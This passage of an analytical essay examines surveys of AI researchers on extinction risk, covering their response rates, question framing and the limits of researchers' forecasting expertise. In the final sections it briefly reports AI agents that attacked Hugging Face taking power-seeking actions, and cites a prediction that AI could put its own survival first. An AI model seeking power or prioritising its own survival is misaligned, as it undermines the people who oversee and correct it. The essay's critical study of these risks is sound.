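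She criticises the London survey for a response rate of only 4%, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are correct. The team sent 99,516 invitations, 7,595 people (7.6%) started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who answered any question, so it is fairer to compare it with the 7.6%, though it is still about twice as high. AI Impacts also did more to measure how non-response might have biased its results.

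Both surveys probably miss many of the people who build the most advanced systems. More than three quarters of the London respondents worked at universities or research organisations. AI Impacts finds its respondents through their publications, and leading companies now publish less. Palisade Research has tried to fill this gap by interviewing current and former employees of those companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, one interviewee put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and another at 10% or more. But Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and included a disproportionate number from safety teams, so the interviews can't show what a typical employee thinks.

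### Whether the questions shape the answers

O'Donovan and colleagues also object to AI Impacts asking researchers for a probability of extinction. They argue that the question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

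The criticism of how the questions were framed is partly right, and AI Impacts' own results support it. In 2023, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but did not give the same odds for every *occupation* until 2116, even though the two questions describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that no single answer is a reliable guide, so they ask about the same subject in several ways.

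Karger and colleagues (2023) found an even larger effect, which both Grace's paper and her FAQ discuss. When members of the public first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI fell by a factor of almost a million. Grace answers that this result is surprising and that, as far as she knows, nobody has replicated it. She also thinks that a researcher who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This is a persuasive defense of the median, but it doesn't make 5% a precise estimate.

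The complaint that the surveys ignore present harms is weaker, because the list of scenarios included misinformation, bias and inequality as well as AI with the wrong goals. Half the respondents also rated everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction.

### Expertise in AI and expertise in politics

People who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. Karger and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Nobody can yet check which group was closer, and the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved much sooner.

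Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of "non-technical factors". Grace gives two reasons to survey them anyway. The first is that people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys disprove this. The second is that governments have to act on guesses about the future, whether or not they admit it, and the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than those of whichever official is in charge.

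These are good reasons to investigate the danger, but they are better evidence for Sutskever's prediction that AI could put its own survival first than for his prediction about permanent dictatorships. AI researchers know a lot about how hard it is to give a system the right goals, so the 57% who thought Russell's problem harder than other problems in the field were judging something close to their own work. Their work gives them little insight into how long a dictatorship would last. A survey of scholars who study why regimes fall would be more useful on that question, particularly if it asked them to assume that AI could replace soldiers and officials.

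### What the surveys did not measure

None of these surveys includes researchers' estimates of how likely AI is to put its own survival first. In the closest question, AI Impacts asked researchers in its 2023 survey whether at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, "take actions to attain power."

That answer now looks too cautious if the phrase covers any action that gives an AI system more control, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face took such actions 17 years before the date in the question. But respondents may have been thinking of an AI that wants power over people, which was not those agents' main aim.

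The surveys do not report an estimate for permanent dictatorship either. Some respondents may not have counted it as what AI Impacts calls "permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", because the dictator would still be human, even though almost everyone else would be powerless. Grace admits that it isn't clear which outcomes people had in mind, and some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their comments. The surveys therefore can't show how much of the 5% or 10%, if any, is for dictatorship.

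The 73% who were seriously concerned about authoritarian control were answering the first of the three questions about dictatorship, whether AI helps rulers. The survey had no question about how long those rulers would last. A researcher could give the scenario the highest rating because of how such a government would treat its people, and still expect the government to fall within twenty years.
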